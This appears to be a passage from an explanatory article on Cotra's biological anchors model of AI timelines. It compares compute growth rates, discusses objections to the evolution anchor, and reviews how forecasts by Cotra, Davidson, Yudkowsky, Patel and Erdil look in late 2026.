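The forecast date depends on the assumed growth rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and that better algorithms make it three times as effective each year. Together, these increase "effective" compute about 10.7-fold a year.

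| What grows | Growth per year | Years to close 14 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Power of ordinary computers, from Shulman and Bostrom | 1.41-fold | 94 |
| Training compute, from Astral Codex Ten | 3.6-fold | 25 |
| Training compute, the example above | 4.5-fold | 21 |
| Training compute since 2020, from Epoch AI | 5-fold | 20 |
| Effective compute, from Astral Codex Ten | 10.7-fold | 14 |

Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead adds two years to the first row and about half a year or less to the others.

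The first row is so much slower because it covers only improvements in computers. Training compute has also grown because companies spend more and train for longer, but those increases can't continue for decades. At Shulman and Bostrom's rate, better computers would supply about three of the 14 orders of magnitude over 21 years. If a large training run costs $1 billion today, covering the other eleven by spending more would take $10^20, around a million times the world's yearly output. Even on the last row, the final run would cost about $300 trillion. The shorter waits therefore don't predict when someone will have evolution's budget.

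The gap may also be wider than 14 orders. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* objects that natural selection acted on whole organisms in a physical world, so a guaranteed upper bound has to include bodies and surroundings as well as neurons. At one operation per atom per second, the post puts the total at 10^70, but the inputs it lists multiply to 10^60:

10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60.

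That is 33 orders of magnitude above the largest training run, or about 50 years at 4.5-fold annual growth and 220 years at the slow rate. The objection is sound if the aim is a guarantee. It weakens the upper bound but doesn't turn it into a lower bound, and according to the post itself, nobody is likely to run into it. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a discussion of how much computing simulations need, one commenter likewise replied that developers will never get anywhere near evolution's total, so how fast they approach it hardly matters.

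### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Cotra's date now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed, largely from one study of image recognition, that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 percent a year. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied, which compounds over five years to a factor of 140,000 instead of 600.

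Tom Davidson's later version of the model had given a median of 2043. In 2025 John Crox put the newer growth figures into it and got 2030. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a few rough inputs, and had singled out her forecast of algorithmic progress as poorly supported.

The choice of anchors mattered much less. Astral Codex Ten finds that a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days is the most plausible anchor, and that using it alone barely changes the model's dates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel each other out. Evolution's budget, the largest number in the report, had little influence on the forecast.

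The anchors can also be used to measure progress roughly. Cotra stated them assuming 2020 methods, so later efficiency gains count towards them. If algorithms became three times as efficient in each of the six years since 2020, a run of 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 in 2020 terms, which is past the lifetime anchor. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach the short-horizon anchor in about two years, the medium-horizon anchor in four and a half, the long-horizon anchor in seven and the evolution anchor in eleven. The later dates are less reliable because they require more years of rapid growth in spending.

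Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra's median implied, but wrong about how developers would build it. He had suspected that the performance of larger versions of GPT-3 would level off not far above the original's. According to Astral Codex Ten, the relation between computation and performance has mostly held, and no change as radical as he expected has occurred.

Forecasters now have AI systems to observe, so they rely less on comparisons with biology. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, shortened his forecast in November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics,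 which he took as a guide to what might happen in AI research.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. Even if training compute grew fivefold every year until then, the largest training run would use about 6 × 10^36 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Cotra's estimate for evolution.
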